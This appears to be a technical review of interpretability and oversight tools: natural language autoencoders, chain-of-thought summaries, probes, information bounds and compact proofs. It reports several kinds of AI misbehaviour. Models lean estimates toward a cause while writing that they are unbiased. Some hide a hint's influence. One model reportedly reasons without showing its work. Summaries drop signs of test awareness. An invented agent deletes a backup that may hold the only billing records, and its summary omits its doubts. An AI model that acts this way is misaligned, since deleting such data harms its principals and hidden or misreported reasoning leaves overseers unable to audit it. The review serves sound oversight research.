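For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor compared the NLA's explanation with explanations of eight other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote explanations to change a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of comparisons with these altered versions, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the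 50% expected from guessing.

The geometry explains why one wrong word matters so little. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. The change is also almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle,

cos(22°) × cos(1.6°) ≈ cos(22.06°)

so the error grows by only 0.06 degrees, which matches what Denamganaï measured for the rivals. An account of a different conversation adds almost 24 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees on average, so the reconstructor penalized the same claims in new words far more than it penalized a new falsehood.

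A second experiment makes it unlikely that the rivals won or lost because an outside model wrote them. The outside model's median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way to another conversation's account, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2%. The rivals kept the word order and at least 96% of the original tokens.

A bigger problem is that the experiment treats the NLA's own explanation as true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the checkable claims in explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims. If so, the 60.2% figure does not cleanly measure how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. The deletion tests on Claude's NLAs suggest that the reconstructor might do better when the original claims are true.

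The result also comes from one NLA, one random seed and one token position per conversation. The finding on identification has some support elsewhere. Denamganaï cites work by Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classified the same activations better. To improve discrimination, Denamganaï proposes adding a training term that penalizes the NLA whenever a rival account scores nearly as high as the true one.

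Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion by changing, one at a time, 1,517 specific claims in the explanations of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. About 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Dingeto calls this figure a lower bound because, in a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share is about 7.5%.

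Dingeto also found the kind of private code that paraphrasing can't detect, in a toy setting with stories built from a template, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of false wording it depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but it still depended on true claims. Small models writing from a template may develop codes more easily than large ones writing prose, so this result is a reason to run the swap on real NLAs, not proof that they use codes.

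### Whether confabulation grows

Studies disagree about how training affects accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. In the false-summary experiment, the normal NLA's plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues found that the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points during ordinary training.

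The studies used different models, judges and rules for counting claims. A change in the mix of claims could also explain some of the disagreement. If an NLA had Opus 4.6's accuracy, 64% on themes and 24% on details, and the share of details in its claims rose from half to four fifths, its overall accuracy would fall from 44% to 32% with no loss of accuracy on either kind of claim. Such a shift would fit Lek and colleagues' finding that explanations become more specific to their source, but none of the three studies separates its effect from a real loss of accuracy.

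If reconstruction reliably rewarded true claims, false ones should become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because of their deletion results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a different reading of those results. Deleting a false but related claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the context. True claims would then do best because they are usually the closest.

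One could object that small open models are a poor guide to Claude. *some observations about nla explanations* judges the Claude explanations much better than those for open models, which mostly describe surface features of the input. It suggests that Claude is a more capable verbalizer and that Anthropic's different reinforcement learning algorithm may also help.

Some evidence supports this reply. The rate of unsupported claims fell from 92.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to about 76% for the 27-billion and 70-billion ones, although the lack of improvement between the last two suggests that size alone won't solve the problem. The Opus 4.6 NLA was also far more accurate than the small Qwen one, despite a lower FVE (0.61 compared with 0.70). This supports the case for large verbalizers, but it is also more evidence that FVE is a poor measure of whether an explanation is true.

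The conditional-mean flaw doesn't depend on model size, and most of the Opus 4.6 NLA's specific claims were still wrong. A more capable verbalizer may get more claims right by inferring them from a few clues, but that wouldn't show that the activation contained those facts. Repeating the false start on a Claude model would be the most direct way to find out whether a capable verbalizer corrects bad summaries or learns to exploit them, but none of these studies did that.

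### Rewarding accuracy

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, training can reward accuracy directly. Zhao and colleagues do this in their method for recovering the source text from an activation. For each activation, the model writes eight versions of the text. Each version's score depends on how well another model can answer one question about the gist and one about a detail, and on how many names and numbers match the source. The model then learns to favor the higher-scoring versions.

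Four rounds of this training with activations from Llama-3.1-8B raised the gist score from 0.42 to 0.59 and the detail score from 0.50 to 0.62, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the best earlier method. But the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28%, so the reward seems to have encouraged repetition too.

Lek and colleagues note that supervising NLAs with the source text could reduce unsupported claims but would bias explanations away from what can be learned from the activations alone. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect when their heavily supervised NLA defaulted to vague statements.

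Rewarding dependence on the activation also has problems. Dingeto tried to train a verbalizer to make claims that affected the reconstruction more. The reward went up because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but an independent check found no increase in the number of claims that mattered.

### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto therefore proposes to change the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches simple linear classifiers to one of the model's layers during training. The classifiers have to predict content that the developers chose in advance, such as which of 64 words occurred in the recent text, and the model trains on both tasks at once:

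total loss = language-modeling loss + w × classifiers' loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts. Dingeto found that an alternative, training the model so that its activations match their reconstructions, destroys information because the easiest way to improve the match is to remove whatever the reconstruction misses.

With RECAP, new probes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, detected the 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it. The model's loss rose by 0.010, which is within the noise and lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which lowers that probability by about 13% to 18%, so the model's predictions get worse as the list grows.

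An NLA trained on the new model did better. Between 44% and 46% of the context words it named were present, compared with 6% for an NLA on the ordinary model. But it named only 29% of the words that were present, and a probe that named the same share was right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. This is clear evidence that a verbalizer can omit information that is easy to read from the activation.

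Dingeto suggests having the verbalizer propose claims and a probe check them against the activation. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with whichever false word keeps the reconstruction score highest. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word would normally cause. The probe still detected the false claims with an AUC of 0.95, because editing the text doesn't change the activation. On the ordinary model, the probe fell to chance against these swaps, so reading the activation helps only if the relevant content is easy to find there.

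RECAP gave the probe no advantage for words that weren't on the list. Its effect also wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. The model may not use the content it has learned to make readable, since its behavior barely changed when Dingeto replaced the readable activations. The method seems best suited to a short list of known concerns, and it lacks the main attraction of NLAs, whose descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for.

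## Summaries of a model's written reasoning

A summarizer works from text, unlike a verbalizer. Reasoning models write out their work, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI says this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. With several of the leading commercial models, users can't read the chain of thought and see at most a summary of it.

Two translations therefore separate the reader from the model's computation. The model puts some of its computation H into written reasoning C, and a summarizer turns C into a summary S:

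H → C → S

If the summarizer sees only the written reasoning, the summary can't contain more information about the model's internal states than the reasoning does. In symbols, I(H;S) ≤ I(H;C), where H is the internal states, S is the summary and C is the reasoning. The same inequality limits any reader of a translation. Even a perfect summary reproduces whatever is wrong with the reasoning.

The evidence on the first step, from computation to written reasoning, is mixed. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above some threshold or, in a mirrored prompt, below it. Claude Opus 4.8's estimates leaned toward the good cause, yet in its raw reasoning it almost always wrote that it meant to be unbiased. *Why Models Know But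 Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and found that in 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. But in tests described in METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when models needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers say this of OpenAI's Astra, and The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* links the change to a technique that also improved the model's performance.

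### What users get to see

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can instead get a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, they have to request even the summary, because the field is empty by default. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarizing. According to an older Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries.

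OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2, either. It provides summaries on request, and may require an organization to verify its identity first. Its open-weight gpt-oss models do provide their full reasoning text, as a user noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and recommends reading them when a response isn't what the user expected.

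OpenAI's main concern is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a company report in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than students trained on high-level summaries. This explains why OpenAI protects the reasoning text, but it is also indirect evidence that the summaries left out something useful. It is unclear how much this applies to the summaries customers see, which may be more or less detailed than those in the experiment.

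Customers of all three companies pay for the full reasoning. O’Shei objects that they also need to read it, because it often contains the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong.

Raw reasoning is hard to read, which is a good reason to offer summaries. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had to find errors in raw reasoning described it as too long, repetitive and badly organized, and some complained that it had no summary. They struggled most to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. But signs of a model's uncertainty also tend to appear in these corrections and branches, so a summarizer that makes the text easy to follow may remove what an auditor is looking for.

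In a longer conversation, Anthropic's server restores Claude's full reasoning, rather than the summary, before Claude continues, so Claude can act on a doubt that the user never read about.

### Raw text and summary compared

Direct comparisons are rare. Betley and colleagues obtained raw reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 on four of their tasks and found it three to four times as long as the summaries. They compared one set of runs in raw form with another set in summarized form, so their figures show differences between averages, not what happened to any one text. An AI judge classified both sets:

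| What the judge found | Raw reasoning | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Clear awareness of being tested (donation bets) | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Weak signs of such awareness (donation bets) | 53% | 29% |
| Admission of bias (donation bets) | never | sometimes |
| Claim to be unbiased (AI bubble question) | 39.1% | 24.7% |

The weak signs include remarks that the prompt looks like an attempt at manipulation. In the last row, a user who is thinking of investing in Anthropic asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst.

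A monitor that reads only summaries would find about half as much test awareness. For an auditor who reads 20 transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one clear case would fall from 65% (1 − 0.949²⁰) to 41% (1 − 0.974²⁰). A researcher studying unspoken test awareness who had only the summaries would also miss many of the open statements and count them as unspoken.

These rates don't show how many mentions the summarizer dropped. The 2.6% could mean that it kept half of the true mentions, or that it kept fewer and made up others. The second is a real possibility, because summaries of the donation bets sometimes contained admissions of bias, although the raw reasoning never did.

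Betley and colleagues suspect that the summarizer adds a causal link. In their example, a summary might read "still below the 31M threshold, so I need to reconsider my assumptions", where "so" would present the estimate as the model's reason for reconsidering. In raw reasoning, the model tends to note where its estimate falls and then reconsider its assumptions, without connecting the two so explicitly.

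By linking the bet to the estimates, this addition may make the summary a more accurate account of the computation, since the mirrored prompts show that the bet did influence the estimates. That accuracy would be luck, because the summarizer has no access to the computation. The summary would still misreport the text, and an auditor who wanted to know what the model wrote would wrongly think that the written reasoning disclosed more than it did.

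The two forms gave broadly similar results on the other three tasks. When the model had to pick an activity at random, its raw reasoning more often included a warning that it can't choose truly at random. The summaries presumably left this warning out.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares individual reasoning traces with their summaries, so readers can see exactly what changed. It covers 18 pairs from Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all on competition mathematics. An AI judge helped pick out suspicious cases, and the researchers read every pair. In a separate measurement on programming problems, the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summaries.

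In one geometry problem, Opus wrote that it seemed to remember an area of 225√3/2, added a question mark, then dropped the guess and calculated 507√3. The summary presented the guess as a finding, misstated it as 225, and two sentences later gave the area as 507√3. An attentive reader would notice that the two areas conflict but couldn't tell that the model had never relied on the first.

In nine of the 18 Opus texts, the model stated the answer before deriving it. Eight of the nine summaries kept this order. The ninth changed "Let me verify by computing" to "Let me set up coordinates", so a reader could think the calculation produced an answer that the model already had. The original wording is the most important part of the text for someone studying whether written reasoning produces the answer or only justifies it.

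The worst summary came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had counted 1,920 favorable pairings of twelve letters out of 10,395 possible pairings, simplified the fraction and ended with a few notes on formatting. The summary covered only the notes and contained no mathematics. It also called the user's request for a step-by-step answer "a great way to clarify things", although the model had mentioned the request in its notes without praising it.

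The paper describes these failures but gives no overall rate, and 33 pairs are too few to estimate one well. Its copies of the hidden text may also contain small errors. The paper suggests that the failures occur because a less capable model is summarizing a more capable model's reasoning, which fits the GPT example particularly well.

A sample in OpenAI's documentation raises the same suspicion. Asked for the capital of France, the model answers in six words. The summary of its reasoning is about 75 words long and includes the thought that a hint of the charm of Paris might be nice. The model may have considered this, but the summarizer may equally have added it because it fits how thinking about Paris usually sounds, and a reader can't tell which without the raw text.

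Sometimes there was no summary at all. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, another thread on its forum, OpenAI confirmed that this happened with its older o3 model, particularly when the request included tools. A missing summary is a bigger problem in those cases because a model that can use tools can do more damage.

### A summary that is accurate and still misleads

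In an invented example, a company asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent writes: "This is a backup folder. It is large. Nobody has opened it for months. I can't read its index. It may hold the only copy of the billing records. I'll delete it." The manager sees this summary: "I found a large backup folder that nobody had opened for months and decided to delete it."

All four claims in the summary appear in the source, so it would score 100% on the claim-by-claim scoring that researchers use for NLA explanations. The conclusion is also correct. But the summary omits two of the source's six claims, and those two are the reasons a manager would have stopped the deletion.

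Because the source is text, we can also list its claims and count how many appear in the summary. Here, four of six do, or 67%. We can't do this for an activation, because nobody has a complete list of what it contains.

A summary has to leave things out, so a low count of retained claims isn't a fault in itself. An auditor would therefore count the kinds of claims that matter most, such as doubts, abandoned plans and mentions of being tested. A researcher could also insert such claims into the reasoning. If they added one sentence of doubt to each of 200 reasoning texts and found it in 90 of the summaries, the summarizer would have kept 45% of the added doubts. This test needs no access to the model's activations, and the researcher knows what was added to each text. But it measures only the summarizer, so it can't reveal doubts the model never wrote down.

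### Who can make the comparison

The main obstacle to checking these summaries is that developers don't release the raw reasoning of hosted models, whereas anyone can study the activations of an open-weight model. Anthropic's newer models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Outsiders can measure how much shorter a summary is than the reasoning, because the companies report how many reasoning tokens they bill for, but they can't see what it leaves out. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. The published comparisons are consistent with this for most of the mathematics, but they make it doubtful for signs of test awareness, which are often side remarks.

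Outside evaluators have said little in public about whether summaries are enough for their work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used extracts from GPT-5's reasoning when it assessed that model. Lucas Sato of METR said that the public version of its report leaves out some of the longer extracts. He also said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, which readers of the public version cannot fully check.

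*Why Models Know But Don't Say* concludes more generally that monitors need access to a model's reasoning, although the reasoning won't reveal every influence. When a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, a monitor that read only the answer missed the acknowledgment 55.4% of the time, and more than 90% of the time for two of the models. The study didn't test summaries, which presumably reveal more than the answer but less than the full reasoning.

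The most useful test would be to run the same monitor on the raw reasoning and the summary of each transcript, and count how often its verdicts differ. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Developers have both texts, so they could do this without releasing the reasoning they want to protect.

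## Methods that bound the distortion

Comparing a monitor's verdicts on full reasoning with its verdicts on summaries would give an estimate of the distortion that applies only to transcripts like those tested. A bound is stronger because the distortion can't exceed it in any case where its assumptions hold. Methods for checking translation layers give a few true bounds and many estimates, which are easy to confuse because both are numbers.

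### How much a text can carry

A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different texts of L tokens, so a text of that length can carry at most L·log₂ V bits, regardless of who writes or reads it. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, or 17.2 bits per token, so a 150-token explanation carries at most about 2,600 bits.

Rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits that an approximate description needs. For one Gaussian number with variance σ², a description with an average squared error of D takes at least

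½ log₂(σ²/D) bits

An FVE of 0.70 leaves 0.3 of the variance as error. If all 3,584 numbers in a Qwen2.5-7B activation varied equally and independently, reaching that FVE would take

(3584/2) × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 3,100 bits

That is more than the explanation can carry. With 2,600 bits, the FVE could not exceed 0.63. Yet the NLA with normal summaries in the Carthage experiments reached 0.70 on this model with explanations of at most 150 tokens, so real activations can't be like this. Most of their variance must lie in fewer directions, or they must follow other patterns that make them easier to describe. (For given variances, independent Gaussian numbers are the hardest to describe.)

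Suppose 100 directions hold 80% of the variance and the other 3,484 hold the rest. A text that explains 87.5% of the variance in the first group and none in the second has an FVE of 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. This takes as little as (100/2) × log₂ 8 = 150 bits, or one bit per token. A text can therefore have a high FVE and still lose everything in 3,484 directions. The lost content could matter, since the J-lens directions active at any moment in Claude explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. If the same is true of Qwen, everything in its active J-lens directions could fit in the 30% that the NLA misses.

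The length limit is also very loose, because real text is predictable. A tighter one compares the probability π(z|h) that the verbalizer gives its explanation z with the probability q(z) from any language model that hasn't seen the activation:

I(H;Z) ≤ average of log₂(π(z|h)/q(z))

For example, if the verbalizer's tokens average 2 bits each under its own probabilities and 3 bits under the other model's probabilities, q, then 150 tokens carry at most 150 × (3 − 2) = 150 bits. The inequality holds for any q, and a better q makes the limit tighter. Anyone with an open verbalizer could estimate the limit, with some sampling error in the average.

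### From bits to a reader's accuracy

Fano's inequality turns a limit on information into a limit on how often a reader can be right. If there are M equally likely answers and the text carries I bits about which is correct, the reader's error rate P satisfies

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

A reader who has to pick one of 1,000 possible hidden goals using a text that carries 5 bits of information about the goal will be wrong at least 40% of the time. With few options, the formula is too weak to be useful. For the translator that reports only "animal" or "vehicle", it shows only that the error rate is at least zero, although the true rate is one half.

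The inequality also works in reverse, so a reader's success proves that the text carries information. Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, so by a sharper form of the inequality they must carry at least 9.3 bits. A perfect score would prove only 10 bits. In Denamganaï's identification test, each explanation had eight rivals from other conversations, so a perfect score proves only log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits. A rough idea of the topic could supply that much, which helps explain how an NLA can pass such a test and still do poorly against rivals that differ in one claim.

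### What the activation has to offer

None of these limits can be used to detect when a text adds something that isn't in the activation. To tell whether a text omits or adds something specific, researchers need to know what the activation contains. They usually use a probe to find out, but a flexible probe may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the activation.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. In a control task, each word type gets an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 97% is mostly evidence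 that it can memorize.

Hewitt and Liang found that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In ELMo, an early language model, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second. A similar control would suit the probe that recovered secret words from failing activation oracles, with each fine-tuned model given an arbitrary label.

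*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* measures in bits what a limited reader can extract. For a property T of an activation H and a family F of readers, such as all linear probes, the usable information is

I_F(H → T) = (lowest loss without H) − (lowest loss with H)

The loss is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the reader assigns to the right answer. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, a reader without the activation has a loss of 1 bit. A linear probe that typically assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits, so it has extracted 0.68 bits. Someone who reads only the explanation and typically assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6 has extracted 0.26 bits.

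When measured on fresh data, both figures are lower bounds on what the activation and the text contain about the property, apart from sampling error. The gap of 0.42 bits suggests that the explanation omits something but doesn't prove it, because a better reader might get more from the text. A proof would need an upper bound on what the text conveys about the property. A limit of 2,600 bits is too loose for this, because the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit.

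Comparisons between explanations need similar care, because a wrong explanation can make the right answer less likely than no explanation would. Suppose that, in the test Lek and colleagues ran on pairs of similar sources, the right answer has a probability of 0.8 with the right explanation, 0.2 with the other source's explanation, and 0.5 with none. The right explanation then raises the probability by a factor of 1.6, and the wrong one lowers it by a factor of 2.5, which together produce the fourfold difference. Only the factor of 1.6 measures what the right explanation adds, so Lek and colleagues also report the two parts separately.

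### Reliability claim by claim

An auditor who has to act on one sentence needs to know how often sentences of that kind are right, but the measured rate can depend on the procedure. Dingeto's audit changed claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction depended on 4.2% of them with the most lenient cutoff and 1.6% with the strictest. An edit that changes more than its target claim can inflate the figure severalfold, so Dingeto checked the edits too. Much of the missing detail also seems to be absent from the activation, since a probe was about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the gist.

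In the toy setting with template stories, Dingeto also built a monitor with one probe for each kind of fact. It flags a claim when a probe contradicts it with more than 90% confidence. On the ordinary model, every flag was correct, but the monitor caught only 27 of 733 false claims because most of the facts were too hard to read from the activation. If the flagged claims were independent, 27 correct flags with no errors would give 95% confidence that at least 89% of such flags are right. But all 27 flags come from one scenario and one training run, so the real uncertainty is greater.

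Reliability figures can also go out of date. When Dingeto trained the target model further, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the information was still there. A linear map plus a constant, fitted on pairs of old and new activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. A developer who updates a model therefore has to recalibrate its monitors or remeasure their reliability.

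### Predicting what the model will do

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translation layers help predict a model's behavior. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in real conversations and edits the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. For instance, it described the output of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After an AI agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

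Each edit yields a question about whether it would change how often the behavior occurs. The answer is yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues left out edits in between, along with results that didn't repeat, edits that changed several things at once and behaviors with only a vague cause. This left 1,294 questions about Gemma. An AI predictor answered them from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives the AUC for each setup:

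| Predictor | Conversation alone | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them clearly worsened Gemini's performance. More tool calls and more token positions made no difference for Opus 4.8, and the tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target.

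The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

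In one conversation, Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc" for a user who hadn't named a channel, copying it from another tool's default setting. Because xqc is also a famous streamer, the NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

These results are a serious problem for claims that activation readers explain ordinary behavior, but they don't show that the tools are useless. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors with models fine-tuned to hide a quirk, which often shows up as content absent from the prompt. Denamganaï argues that an activation reader can beat a transcript reader only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. The transcripts in CHIVE left room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because the effects of some edits may be unpredictable without running them. Karvonen and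 colleagues also had to exclude interventions, which would come close to running the experiment itself.

They also tested the idea that NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Given only a description of Claude's habit of answering English prompts in other languages, Opus 4.1 listed malformed training data among its first three guesses about the cause in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. This makes the NLA's part in that discovery less impressive, although the NLA may still have helped the researchers choose between plausible guesses.

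### What an intervention can certify

Misreading is the distortion that interventions expose best. The translator that swaps two digits calls the dog's state "bus". If a researcher uses the same translator to write "bus" into the model, the translator produces the dog's state. The model then behaves as if it had seen a dog instead of a bus, which reveals the error.

But the same test won't catch the translator that outputs "brown dog". Writing "brown dog" into the model also produces the dog's state, and the model then produces text about dogs, which seems to confirm the whole phrase. An intervention tests only the change in output that a label predicts, so any other label that predicts the same change also passes. A success therefore supports the direction but doesn't establish the exact wording.

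A fair comparison of lenses, SAEs and probes must also account for how far each one moves the activation, so Bhalla and colleagues measured that distance. Some methods need an approximation to write a change back to the activation. The logit lens, for example, has no exact inverse, so they used a pseudoinverse, a standard substitute.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that every case study in the original NLA paper was confirmed by a different method. This is good evidence for those findings, but it doesn't show that a new, unchecked explanation is correct.

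### Certified limits on features

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for the worst case around a given sentence. They studied SAEs and transcoders, which predict an MLP's output instead of rebuilding its input. They first replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, the two lists shared about eight or nine features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the lists shared about two. In one example, the features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed to features for workplace culture.

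An attack like this finds one bad input but can't rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore enclosed the activations of the altered sentences in a continuous region and used a verifier to compute an upper limit on how far the SAE or transcoder could be from the real computation anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, both this certified gap and the largest gap that attacks found were larger in later layers, so the increase can't be due only to the verifier overestimating the gap.

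Training an SAE with this limit in mind reduced its certified gap by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee a continued place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't track a region of inputs through a whole language model.

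### Proofs that use an explanation

Compact proofs come closest to a worst-case guarantee for an explanation of a whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so one can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding the model allows a shorter proof.

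The researchers found that the attention head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. To use this in a proof, they first showed that a model that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different integers, must also be right on the more complicated inputs made from them. This leaves far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs replace more of the model with the simple description and assume the worst case for everything the description leaves out.

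| Proof | Computation needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1 | 99.92% |
| Check the simple inputs | about 1/4,000,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the full description | about 1/67,000,000 | 70.2% |
| Same, with cruder limits on errors | about 1/67,000,000 | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two parts of a model contribute y and −y to a score, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0. A crude proof uses the worst value of each part separately, 0 and −10, so it guarantees only that the sum is at least −10. The better proof avoids much of this loss by taking a single worst case over what the two parts have in common.

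A wrong explanation can't make such a proof false, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything left unexplained. It can only make the proved accuracy lower or the proof longer. In these models, more faithful descriptions tended to give better bounds for the same length of proof. But the theorem is about the model's accuracy, not the English sentence that describes its method. It also requires a mathematical definition of correct behavior, which nobody has for "the model suspects a test".

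### How far the proofs have scaled

Progress since 2024 has been limited. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks (2024)* applied the method to small networks that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. Its new interpretation led to shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy than those based on earlier interpretations. *Modular addition without black-boxes (2024)* analyzed an MLP, which the first study had left out. It showed that the MLP approximately computes an integral, and aimed for bounds that can be computed in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the network on every input.

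People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary that represents many layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer. For the full model, the accumulated errors were so large that the bound ruled out nothing.

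*Towards Verifiable Transformers (2026)* designs and modifies models so that a solver can check claims about individual circuits. The solver either confirms that a circuit matches a symbolic description for every input in a specified domain or returns a counterexample. This can certify a precise description of one circuit, but not the behavior of a whole language model on arbitrary text.

### Errors along a chain

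The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows why many layers are so difficult. If a layer can stretch a difference between two activations by a factor of at most K, the error after that layer satisfies

new error ≤ K × (earlier error) + (error added at this layer)

Suppose the first description is off by 0.1, the next layer can multiply an error by at most K = 5, and describing that layer adds an error of 0.2. The total error is at most 5 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the layer doesn't stretch the first error and the two errors are at right angles, the total is only √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. A proof has to use 0.7 unless the worst case can be ruled out. After ten such layers, the worst-case limit is almost 1.5 million.

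Even within a single attention head, Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated each matrix separately, the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up, which would limit compact proofs however good the interpretation becomes. One proposed alternative is to replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical cases, but this would give up some of the certainty that makes proofs attractive.

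The reliability of a chain of translations depends on how the failures of its steps overlap. Suppose an SAE picks out the right feature 90% of the time and the label is right 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps are right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. Otherwise, the figure can be anywhere from 70%, when the failures never coincide, to 80%, when they overlap as much as possible. With five steps that are each 80% reliable, all five are right 33% of the time if the failures are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be as low as zero.

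The table sorts the checks by what they can guarantee. Noise floors, random-network baselines and matched false rivals are also estimates.

| Check | What it limits or measures | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | information in the text | a fixed vocabulary and maximum length | bound |
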